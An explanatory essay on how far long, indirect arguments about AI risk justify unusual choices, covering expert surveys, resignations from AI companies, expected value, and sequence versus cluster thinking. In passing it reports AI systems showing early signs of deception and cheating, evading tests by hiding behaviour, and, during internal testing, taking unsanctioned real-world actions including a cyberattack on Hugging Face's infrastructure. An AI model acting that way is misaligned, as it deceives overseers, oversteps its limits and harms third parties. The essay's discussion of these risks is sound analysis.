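# Indirect and hard-to-verify arguments in AI safety, and how far they justify unusual political and social choices

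## What makes an argument about AI indirect, and which choices rest on it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The name also covers a loose movement of researchers, company staff and campaigners, many of whom worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, so the case for fearing one, or for any plan to prevent one, depends on reasoning about events that nobody has seen. Because of this reasoning, some people have taken unusual steps, such as founding companies to build the technology they fear, resigning from those companies, or campaigning for a worldwide halt to its development. They often agree about the danger but disagree about how much a long, hard-to-check argument can justify.

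Two arguments define the disagreement. The shorter one is that many experts think advanced AI may kill everyone, so companies should not be free to build it. *Ethical Design Patterns* (Salamon, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that if most experts give something more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, "we probably shouldn't let companies build it".

The other argument starts from the same fear but leads to nearly the opposite advice, that a careful person should help build powerful AI. The reasoning is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one person does, and that someone worse will lead if careful people stay out. Anthropic calls its own work on AI a "calculated bet" of this kind in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave.

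The case for helping to build AI is an indirect argument, meaning that the benefit depends on several uncertain steps between the action and its result. The case against building it is based on a common-sense consideration, a reason most thoughtful people accept without a special theory.

Even the short argument depends on a claim about what experts think, and Salamon's wording overstates it. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports similar medians for four different wordings of the question, with 10% for one of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*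 (2025), which proposes a global halt, cites another 2023 finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

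So it is accurate to say "many experts" but not "most experts", at least at a threshold of 10%. The correction weakens the argument only slightly, since few people would knowingly let a company take a 5% risk with their lives. It is less clear how far to trust the exact numbers, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

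### Danger, plan and licence

Debates about AI often conflate three kinds of argument. In a danger argument, the conclusion is that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. In a plan argument, it is that some course of action would lower that risk. In a licence argument, it is that the plan justifies breaking an ordinary expectation, such as that people do not build what they think may kill everyone, or that scientists publish what they find. Evidence of danger does not show that any particular plan would work, and even a plan that would work may not be one that anyone has the right to carry out.

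Jacob Coxon accepted that AI is dangerous but rejected the argument that a responsible company should therefore race to build it. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. By his account, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build advanced AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes the standard he thought they had failed to meet, which is that rushing to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He was asking how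 sure a private company must be before it takes such a risk on everyone's behalf.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern deep learning, draws the other practical conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which is that people who put safety first should leave the companies building the most capable models. He rejects each company's claim that it alone would deploy the technology morally, though he grants that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI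 companies accountable*, describes his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He is as worried as Coxon, but changing employers doesn't break any ordinary expectation, so he didn't need an argument to justify breaking one.

The decision by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, to join Anthropic in late 2025 is the hardest case to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else would do so anyway. He joined because he judged that Anthropic does more good than harm, and that his work there could help even if he was wrong about the company.

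A reader objected that the essay amounted to a full justification for staying away from the company. The danger alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a person can think the company's overall strategy is inadequate and still expect one job there to reduce the risk. The objection is stronger against the essay's claim that working there can be permissible. Carlsmith doesn't argue for that claim in detail, and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that such work is right for at least some people he knows.

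A justification can also stop holding when circumstances change. Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to get an atomic bomb. Similarly, anyone who justifies building AI by pointing to a worse rival has a duty to keep checking whether that rival is still a threat.

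### Four sources of difficulty

Indirect arguments about AI are hard to check because they have many steps, lack close precedents, get feedback late or never, and concern actions whose effects depend on how other people react.

Carlsmith's reasoning about working at an AI company illustrates the steps. The company must be able to do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting good industry norms or revealing dangerous behaviour in the newest models. It must then do them even when they cost money, and Carlsmith says he is wary of stories that depend on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices. The good it does must outweigh the harm from its share in speeding up the race. Finally, the new employee must do more good there than he would have done elsewhere. Each step is plausible, but a failure at any one could leave the plan useless or harmful.

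Because AI has no clear precedent, people argue from analogies, most often to the atomic bomb, but that history can support opposing conclusions. Saunders would have opposed the first nuclear test if the evidence that it would not ignite the atmosphere had been much weaker, and he suspects that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would have been too high. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is more than a hundred times that, although it covers a decade of development rather than a single test. Bengio cites the United States' 1946 offer to place the bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Supporters of a treaty can read that failure as a missed chance, while people who favour building first can read it as proof that treaties fail.

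People usually correct bad theories through feedback, but feedback on AI safety is scarce. An AI system that behaves well when tested may be safe, or may be good at hiding what it does. Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, names this problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who doped for years without failing the tests meant to catch him. Researchers also cannot learn by trial and error from a failure that ends civilisation.

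Some evidence about the danger of AI has begun to appear. Early in 2026 Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception and cheating among them. Later that year, Nolan recounts, models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents are evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's existence makes the world safer, since nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. Carlsmith tries to imagine that world and likes it less, but he warns that the comparison must account for what Anthropic's staff would have been doing instead.

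Other people's reactions may be the worst of the four. Salamon contrasts buying tea, which has a predictable result because it gets in nobody's way, with pressuring a large part of the public, which often backfires. She thinks efforts to reduce existential risk from AI have backfired fairly often. Companies also react to one another. In September 2026, Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race. A company that enters the race because it distrusts its rivals gives them one more competitor to worry about.

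This last difficulty also affects the direct argument. "Do not build it" is simple advice for one company, but making everyone stop depends on governments, enforcement and the behaviour of people who dislike the idea. Salamon has heard many people she respects argue against her rule because they fear it would give governments too much control, or block a technology that might save billions of lives. A campaign for a halt therefore starts from a common-sense consideration but relies on indirect steps as soon as it has to choose the means.

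### Expected value, and the inside and outside views

People often defend indirect plans by appealing to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a one in five chance of having to cancel a $400 flight. A non-refundable ticket has an expected loss of $80, so it makes sense to pay up to $80 extra for a refundable one.

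By the same arithmetic, with about eight billion people alive, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and one that raises it by as much loses 800,000. The whole case for an action can therefore depend on whether it slightly raises or lowers that chance, which nobody can measure directly. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, warns about how researchers arrive at such numbers. So many futures are possible that a researcher can easily find one in which a favoured project helps, and incentives, or just a strong wish to matter, can bias the search.

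People can also estimate the probabilities either from the details of the case itself, which is called the inside view, or from how similar cases have turned out, which is called the outside view. A couple planning a new kitchen may add up the builder's tasks and expect the work to take six weeks. If their neighbours' kitchens took three months, the outside-view estimate is three months, even though the couple can find no fault in the schedule.

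Someone about to join an AI company takes the inside view by considering its staff, safety policies and rivals. They take the outside view by considering what usually happened to people who joined a powerful institution in order to restrain it. The outside view is hard to apply because it depends on the choice of comparison. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier technologies that alarmed people but turned out to be manageable will have a very different starting point from someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species.

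### The choices at stake

Many responses to the danger need no special justification. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and signing letters is a normal part of public life. The choices below need more justification because each goes against what people ordinarily expect, or has drawbacks that would be worth accepting only if a chain of further events took place.

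- Founders and employees of AI companies build the technology they fear, in the hope of steering it.
- Some researchers speed up parts of AI research now in order to help safety work, or to use up an overhang, which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later cause a sudden jump.
- A scientist may withhold findings that others could use to build dangerous systems sooner, at a cost to open science and outside scrutiny.
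- People seek power, in the form of money, office or influence over a company, so as to hold it when the important decisions come.
- A voter may choose a candidate on AI policy alone and overlook everything else that the candidate would do.
- Campaigners press for a halt, which would delay real benefits for the sake of a safety gain that depends on wide compliance.
- Protesters block entrances, break minor laws or, in a few cases, go on hunger strike, and count on the disruption to win more support than it loses.

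### Four views of such arguments

Some people think anyone who finds an argument sound should act on it, even if the conclusion is strange, because the stakes are high and conventional opinion has often been wrong. Others would give common sense more weight than a long argument, because they think a clever chain of steps is more likely to hide a mistake than a judgement most thoughtful people share. A third group would let arguments change beliefs freely but limit action with fixed rules, such as rules against deception and violence, that no calculation may override. A fourth view, which concerns governments more than individuals, is that public policy should depend on evidence outsiders can check, however persuasive insiders find their own reasoning.

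## The case for acting on a sound argument even when its conclusion is strange

A strange conclusion is far from what people currently believe, but it may still be true. People who would act on a sound argument, however odd it sounds, think first impressions are especially unreliable about AI, because everyone's common sense was formed without experience of anything more capable than a human being. If the premises hold up and the conclusion follows, they think a careful person should believe the conclusion and act on it.

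### Strangeness as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity, and he was often told that the idea was absurd. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that a feeling of absurdity is often a sound guide, as when someone claims that an object will fall upward, but he describes three situations in which it misleads. Someone may know the underlying laws and be able to calculate the answer, as with a helium balloon. Abstract information, such as the results of medical studies, may contradict an everyday impression. Or the subject may change so much that everyday impressions stop applying to it, which he thinks is true of the future over periods of about fifty years. In 1913, for example, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would be transmitted across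 the Atlantic before many years had passed.

Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that people who dismissed forecasts as absurd over the last few centuries did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter objected that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that came true. The objection is a good one, because the comparison depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true. Forecasts are commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. By that measure, someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance does better than someone who always says 50%, as long as fewer than about 15% of the claims come true. Yudkowsky doesn't count how many did. If the true rate were 10%, the best answer would be 10%, and the person who said 1% would lose heavily on each claim that came true. So strangeness is a reason to lower a claim's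 probability, but it rarely justifies ruling the claim out.

Strangeness is even less useful for judging a conclusion when all the alternatives are strange too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted for years that this century could decide the whole future of the galaxy. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, Karnofsky (2021) writes that the idea's "wildness" was probably his biggest single reason for doubt, but that he came to think the alternatives were wild too.

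Someone who waits to see the danger before acting will be too late if the only proof is the catastrophe itself. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people should worry now as much as they expect to worry once they can see advanced AI up close. Many people became worried only when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. If they could have predicted that reaction, they should have been more worried beforehand, because a person's estimate of the risk today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later.

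Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they will soon see an AI system impressive enough to raise their estimate to 20%. Even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 10%, so 2% is too low. This reasoning applies only if the later increase would be a reasonable response to evidence rather than panic.

### Deciding premise by premise

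The view comes with a method, which a donor in 2015 could use to decide whether to fund research on AI alignment. The donor first lists the premises that must be true: that someone will build AI more capable than people, that it may pursue goals nobody intended, that early research can make this less likely, and that too few others are funding it. The donor then gives each premise a probability, estimates how much good the money would do, and compares the expected value with that of the best other use of the money. If the research has the higher expected value, the donor funds it unless someone shows that a premise is false.

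Karnofsky named this way of deciding "sequence thinking" in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might slightly raise the odds that people eventually settle space. The decision-maker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar, then discounts each estimate for doubt. He halves the vaccination charity's estimate because the evidence may be overstated, then halves it again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. He cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination, and 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record.

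After these adjustments, the vaccination charity's estimate falls to a quarter of its original value and the space charity's falls to one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach when the benefit is billions of future lives. People who favour the method accept this result because they see no reason to stop one consideration from deciding the matter if it really is thousands of times as important as the others.

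The method's main advantage is that critics can see exactly which step to dispute. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, broke his case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) into ten propositions and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. A critic can argue that the fourth proposition deserves a much lower probability, whereas someone who just has a bad feeling about the whole idea is far harder to argue with. According to GiveWell, explicit chains of reasoning also produce unconventional ideas and make better predictions possible in unfamiliar settings, where experience offers few patterns to match. Karnofsky thought the world needed more such reasoning, although he preferred a different method for the final choice between options.

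But critics can only attack steps that somebody has written down. If Hanson forgot an eleventh condition that is very unlikely to hold, his conclusion could be badly wrong even if all ten of his estimates are right.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky began as a sceptic, and his account of why he changed his mind is the best-documented case of a strange argument persuading someone with the means to act on it. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the outline, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details.

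Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, from people who later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They pointed him to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He could follow the basic logic, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He concluded that the experts probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them.

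In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published his guess at the main counterargument to MIRI's position. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent that pursued goals on its own, but engineers might instead build a tool that only supplied information. He was disputing one identifiable premise, which is easier to do when an argument is explicit.

Over the next three years, Karnofsky found reasons to doubt both his guess about the experts and his attack on the premise. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and learned that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject and no particular reason for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it drew a good deal of praise. At least one leading researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the critics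 Karnofsky read used the distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015, after reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he had decided that no academic field was responsible for the question and that there was no hidden body of expert opinion against the argument.

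The story only partly supports the view. Karnofsky changed his mind because predictions that followed from his explanation for the experts' silence turned out wrong. His failure to refute MIRI's logic wasn't the reason, since he had been unable to refute it in 2007 as well. He also lists a changing social circle as a minor influence, but it may have mattered more than that, since he was sharing a house with a colleague who had close ties to the movement.

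His second change of mind was about measurable feedback. In 2007 he thought good ideas came mainly from trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting, so he distrusted any project that couldn't work that way. Reading history weakened this belief. His organisation's survey of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy found many that had followed their founders' original plan fairly closely, with less trial and error than he expected. He was also struck by Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who reasoned from simple principles to conclusions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, including the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts.

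Karnofsky came to believe that simple, logical arguments with uncomfortable conclusions are "generally worth paying serious attention to until and unless flaws are uncovered". He thinks such arguments have succeeded too often for luck and selective memory to explain every case. But this is an impression from general reading, and he has no list of equally simple arguments that led people astray. Such arguments exist, and two years earlier he had described some violent fanaticism, including the Marxist kind, as this style of reasoning gone wrong.

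His conclusion is also about attention, which is a smaller commitment than action. In the longer document he still calls it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and says that serious action should wait for thorough investigation. The people who persuaded him generally claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, so he was not accepting that a tiny chance of a vast harm is enough. Open Philanthropy spent 2014 and 2015 looking into AI risk before it made the subject a priority.

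### Yudkowsky's case against deference

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against Karnofsky's starting assumption that respected people would already have taken up an unusual idea if it were any good. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, calls this attitude "modesty". A modest person reasons that anyone who expects to do better than the established experts is probably deluded, because deluded people expect the same thing. The software developer Hal Finney took the idea furthest and proposed following majority opinion on most questions unless there were very good reasons not to.

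Yudkowsky instead asks whether anyone would gain by correcting the supposed mistake. A $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy railway station is probably fake, because someone would have picked up a real one. The stock market is hard to beat for the same reason. But many institutions don't reward people for correcting mistakes. If a central bank's policy is wrong, its governors earn no bonus for fixing it, and outsiders who spot the error can't fix it, so it can last for years even after many people notice it.

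He applies the test to his own field. Before 2015, much effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. A modest observer would have inferred there was no useful work to do. But academics need a steady flow of publications in good journals, and slow, speculative research on a problem that doesn't exist yet is a poor way to get them, so their absence from alignment is weak evidence about whether the problem is real. Karnofsky had reached much the same conclusion by talking to people.

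The book's main example now looks weaker. Yudkowsky had agreed with a group of economists that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank reversed its policy in 2013, and he reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett checked the official figures and found that output hadn't been declining before the change, apart from the fall in the Great Recession. He also found no clear break in the trend afterward. Barnett doesn't claim that the bank was right to create so little money.

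Yudkowsky presented Japan as the rare case in which a government tried what its critics advised, and he misread the result. His error weakens the claim that a well-read outsider can tell when capable people keep getting something wrong. It doesn't undermine the test of incentives, which only explains how they can go on being wrong.

His other main example went better. His wife had severe winter depression, which a small therapeutic lamp didn't relieve but a stay in sunny Chile did. He reasoned that she needed more light, found no published study of the idea, and hung 130 bulbs in their home anyway. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter, and partly disappeared the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. The example supports acting on a simple argument, but a mistake would have cost him only about $600, and few plans for advanced AI are as cheap to test or as easy to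 abandon.

In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky guesses that most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and that anyone who claims to have done so more than ten times is a crackpot. He thinks picking the right side in a dispute between existing experts is much easier, and that an amateur can do it fairly often. By that standard, deciding that AI is dangerous is the easier sort of judgement, since respected scientists already disagree about it. Anyone with a new plan for steering the whole industry to safety is claiming to have made one of the rare improvements on what their civilisation knows.

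### Arguments that nobody has refuted

The hardest objection to the view is that people don't have to act on an argument just because they can't refute it. When Karnofsky tried out abstract arguments about humanity's future on his friends, they told him that the arguments seemed crazy in a way that was hard to refute explicitly. In the GiveWell post he also defends telling someone that he can find nothing wrong with their argument but will still give it little weight. Most people would give a well-spoken stranger with an investment scheme the same reply, even though it sounds evasive.

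There are good reasons to be wary of arguments that AI is dangerous. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) points to selection in which arguments people discover and pass on. Those who find the case for danger convincing may spend years improving it, while those who don't usually move on, so a newcomer meets a polished argument and hasty replies. Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. He still thinks the risk is important, and objects mainly to people who treat catastrophe as nearly certain. According to a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, some machine-learning researchers go further and doubt that abstract argument can support any strong conclusion without more directly relevant data.

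A person can act on these doubts without pretending to have found a flaw in the argument. The discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes an "impression", how things look from one's own reasoning, from a "belief", which also takes into account the chance that the reasoning is wrong and what other sensible people think. Someone might have the impression that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and still believe that the chance is 10%.

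Defenders of the view reply that refusing to act is also a choice and rests on its own assumptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander shows how hard such assumptions are to escape. He had mocked a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have supported the mockery by calculating that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that would assume the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Researching Saudi building costs would in turn assume that the Saudis have no secret technology. Every argument stops at a point where its author finds the alternative too silly to discuss.

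Alexander's point implies that nobody can fairly demand a refutation of every strange idea, but also that a person who dismisses one without refuting it is relying on a judgement that might be wrong. He suggests that people record their predictions. If things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing ideas too quickly.

Someone who does nothing about AI risk is assuming, for instance, that the danger is small, that there will be time to respond later, or that competent people are already handling it. Karnofsky was sceptical early on because he assumed that the experts had good answers they weren't sharing. Once he stated this assumption, he could check it, and he found that it was false. So it is fair to ask people who are unmoved by an argument what they are assuming instead.

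A person can act on an argument without staking everything on it, by investigating further, paying for research, or taking a small step that is easy to reverse. Learning that his assumption was false gave Karnofsky a reason to fund work on AI safety. It would have been a much weaker reason to start building AI, because that decision depends on further premises about rivals and timing, and other people would bear most of the harm if one of those premises were false.

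## The case for letting common sense outweigh a long argument

Karnofsky came to take the argument about AI seriously, but he still doesn't trust a single chain of best guesses to settle a final decision. For final decisions he prefers what he calls cluster thinking, which means weighing several separate perspectives and limiting the influence of any one. People who share this preference accept that common sense can be wrong, but they think that long arguments about unfamiliar subjects often contain hidden mistakes, and that a plan that looks bad from most other perspectives probably is bad, even if nobody can say which step of the argument fails.

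### How cluster thinking limits one argument

The cluster thinker in GiveWell's 2014 essay chooses between the vaccination charity and the space charity, starting from the same facts as someone who multiplies all the estimates together. He counts the vaccination estimate as a strong point for that charity because it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The space estimate is far larger but much less certain, so he counts it as only a weak point for the space charity. He also notes that the vaccination charity seems better run, that experts favour it, and that similar charities have done well. He picks the vaccination charity without having to decide what a space colony would be worth.

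Karnofsky strictly caps the weight he gives uncertain arguments. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. He sets the weight by "robustness", roughly the chance that his view would stay the same if he knew more or thought better, and he asks for more robustness as the proposed action gets stranger. He won't let a shaky argument settle the matter because he may have no idea how probable its conclusion is, not because he thinks it improbable.

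He expects letting common sense outweigh a long argument to improve decisions, partly because mistakes in a long chain of reasoning, such as a forgotten condition, tend to make an unusual plan look better than it is. Correcting them usually leads back towards ordinary behaviour. He also points out that successful forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one from dominating. If one model gave an answer ten billion times as large as the others, the system's programmers would look for a bug. The forecasting evidence comes from fields such as politics and finance, where forecasters learn from many past results, so it is weaker support for using the method on a decision about AI that nobody has faced before.

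Karnofsky's most persuasive example is a drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. They could lower the estimate to allow for being drunk, but they would choose the size of the correction with the same impaired judgement. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can count would protect them better. Sober people need the limit less, though Karnofsky thinks they easily overrate their reasoning.

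Karnofsky still prefers explicit chains for exploring and discussing a question, because cluster thinkers rely heavily on experience that is hard to put into words. He has also noticed that people who reason in explicit chains often ask naive questions about a new subject but end up understanding it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who tend to have sensible opinions early on and improve less with study.

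This leaves some room for acting on strange ideas. Karnofsky will bet on an idea he expects to be partly wrong if the bet helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't get in the way of more promising bets. He says he founded GiveWell in that spirit. Starting a frontier AI company may fail the second condition if it speeds up a race and leaves less time for other people's approaches.

### Whose common sense counts

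The essay credits Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell. In 2013 he proposed that people use common sense as a prior, which is what someone believes before considering new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, shows how to update a prior but not where to get one. According to Econlib (2005), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had in effect already said that priors should come from common sense.

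Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate, which may differ from what the average person believes. These people must show signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as academic or business success. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-equivalent education. He warns against relying on whoever seems most impressive, because people tend to be impressed by those who share their blind spots. By this standard, agreement among an AI company's staff is weak support for the company's strategy, since they chose to work there and they talk mostly to one another.

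He also gives more weight to what trustworthy people conclude than to the reasons they offer. In Java, villagers treated night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see how this could work until they watched villagers feed the rest of the liver to the child. Liver is rich in vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A was causing the blindness. Anyone who judged the remedy by the villagers' mistaken explanation would have rejected a treatment that worked.

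Someone may depart from common sense when they have information or analysis that the coalition would accept if it saw it. In practice, they can test this by trying to convince a wide range of capable people. Winning a debate isn't enough, because the world's cleverest creationist could defeat an ordinary schoolchild in an argument about evolution, and the child would still be right not to change their mind.

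Beckstead thinks his advice is weakest for unusual bets that could bring large gains, would do little harm if they failed, and would show results reasonably soon. Many business ideas and scientific hypotheses are like that. A plan to build powerful AI before a rival does may bring large gains, but failure could be catastrophic and the result might come too late to help. So the founders of AI companies can't rely much on the exception that covers most bold entrepreneurs.

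### When being persuaded is weak evidence

Scott Alexander reaches a similar position from his own experience of being fooled. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first published in 2013, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but couldn't all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and went back to believing the professors.

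This reasoning follows the rules of probability. Suppose someone initially gives a strange historical theory a 1% chance of being true. If they find true and false theories of this kind persuasive equally often, being persuaded is not evidence either way, and their estimate should stay at 1%. If they are persuaded by 90% of true theories and 30% of false ones, being persuaded should raise their estimate to about 3%. How much weight they should give to being persuaded therefore depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field.

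Alexander lets common sense outweigh an argument only on subjects he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are common. He trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He acknowledges that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. But he thinks most people are right not to take them seriously, because otherwise any skilled talker could talk them into anything, including terrorism.

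A law student who had researched the history of eugenics added an example in the comments. In *Buck v. Bell*, the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law, and almost everyone involved had arguments that sounded convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The case supports Alexander's view, since a stubborn refusal to be persuaded led to the better answer, but it poses a difficulty for Beckstead's, because the people who got it wrong were among the most respected in the country.

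Refusing to be persuaded also leaves people with the beliefs they started with. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. In an office where everyone builds AI for a living, it sounds strange to say that they should stop. An employee who ignores strange ideas would keep building AI, while an outsider who did the same would never have begun building it.

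### Discounting a noisy estimate

The view also has a mathematical form. For example, the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, which keeps a beer from coming top on the strength of three enthusiastic reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action would do. Suppose the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance s². Someone estimates that one action has value x. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error has variance e². The best estimate is then an average of 0 and x, with each weighted by one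 divided by its variance:

adjusted value = x · s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 1 and x is 10, the action supposedly does far more good than almost any other. The adjusted value is 5 if e is also 1, but it falls to 1 if e is 3 and to about 0.1 if e is 10. It falls only because the estimate is rougher, since the estimate is still 10 in every case and nobody has found a flaw in it.

The discount is harshest when the roughness grows with the size of the claim. If e equals x and s is 1, the adjusted value is x / (x² + 1), which shrinks as x grows. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Karnofsky uses this result to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless the listener hands over a few dollars. If the listener assumes the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty, a claim of a million is still worth 100, but under the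 formula it is worth about a millionth. He objects to percentage discounts like those in the space example for the same reason, because they look severe but don't increase as the claim gets more extreme.

Comparing many options makes the problem worse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects Karnofsky's essay with the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. If ten plans are all worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 3, the highest estimate will average about 4.6. Someone who compares many ways to make AI safer and picks the most promising should expect it to be less promising than it looks.

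Karnofsky didn't want people to use this formula for real decisions, because they can rarely estimate s and e honestly. He used it to defend habits such as trusting conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support. Another of his habits is especially relevant to the debate about AI: "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require."

### When extreme values are common

The size of the discount depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, points out that such a curve almost rules out extreme values before anyone looks at the evidence. At ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve is roughly 10²² times lower than at its peak. Yet large differences do occur. The reply quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more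 cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones.

A small change in the prior shows how much this matters. Suppose the estimate is still 10, but 99% of actions come from the original bell curve and 1% come from one ten times as wide.

| Typical error of the estimate (e) | Adjusted value, original prior | Adjusted value, 1% from the wider curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

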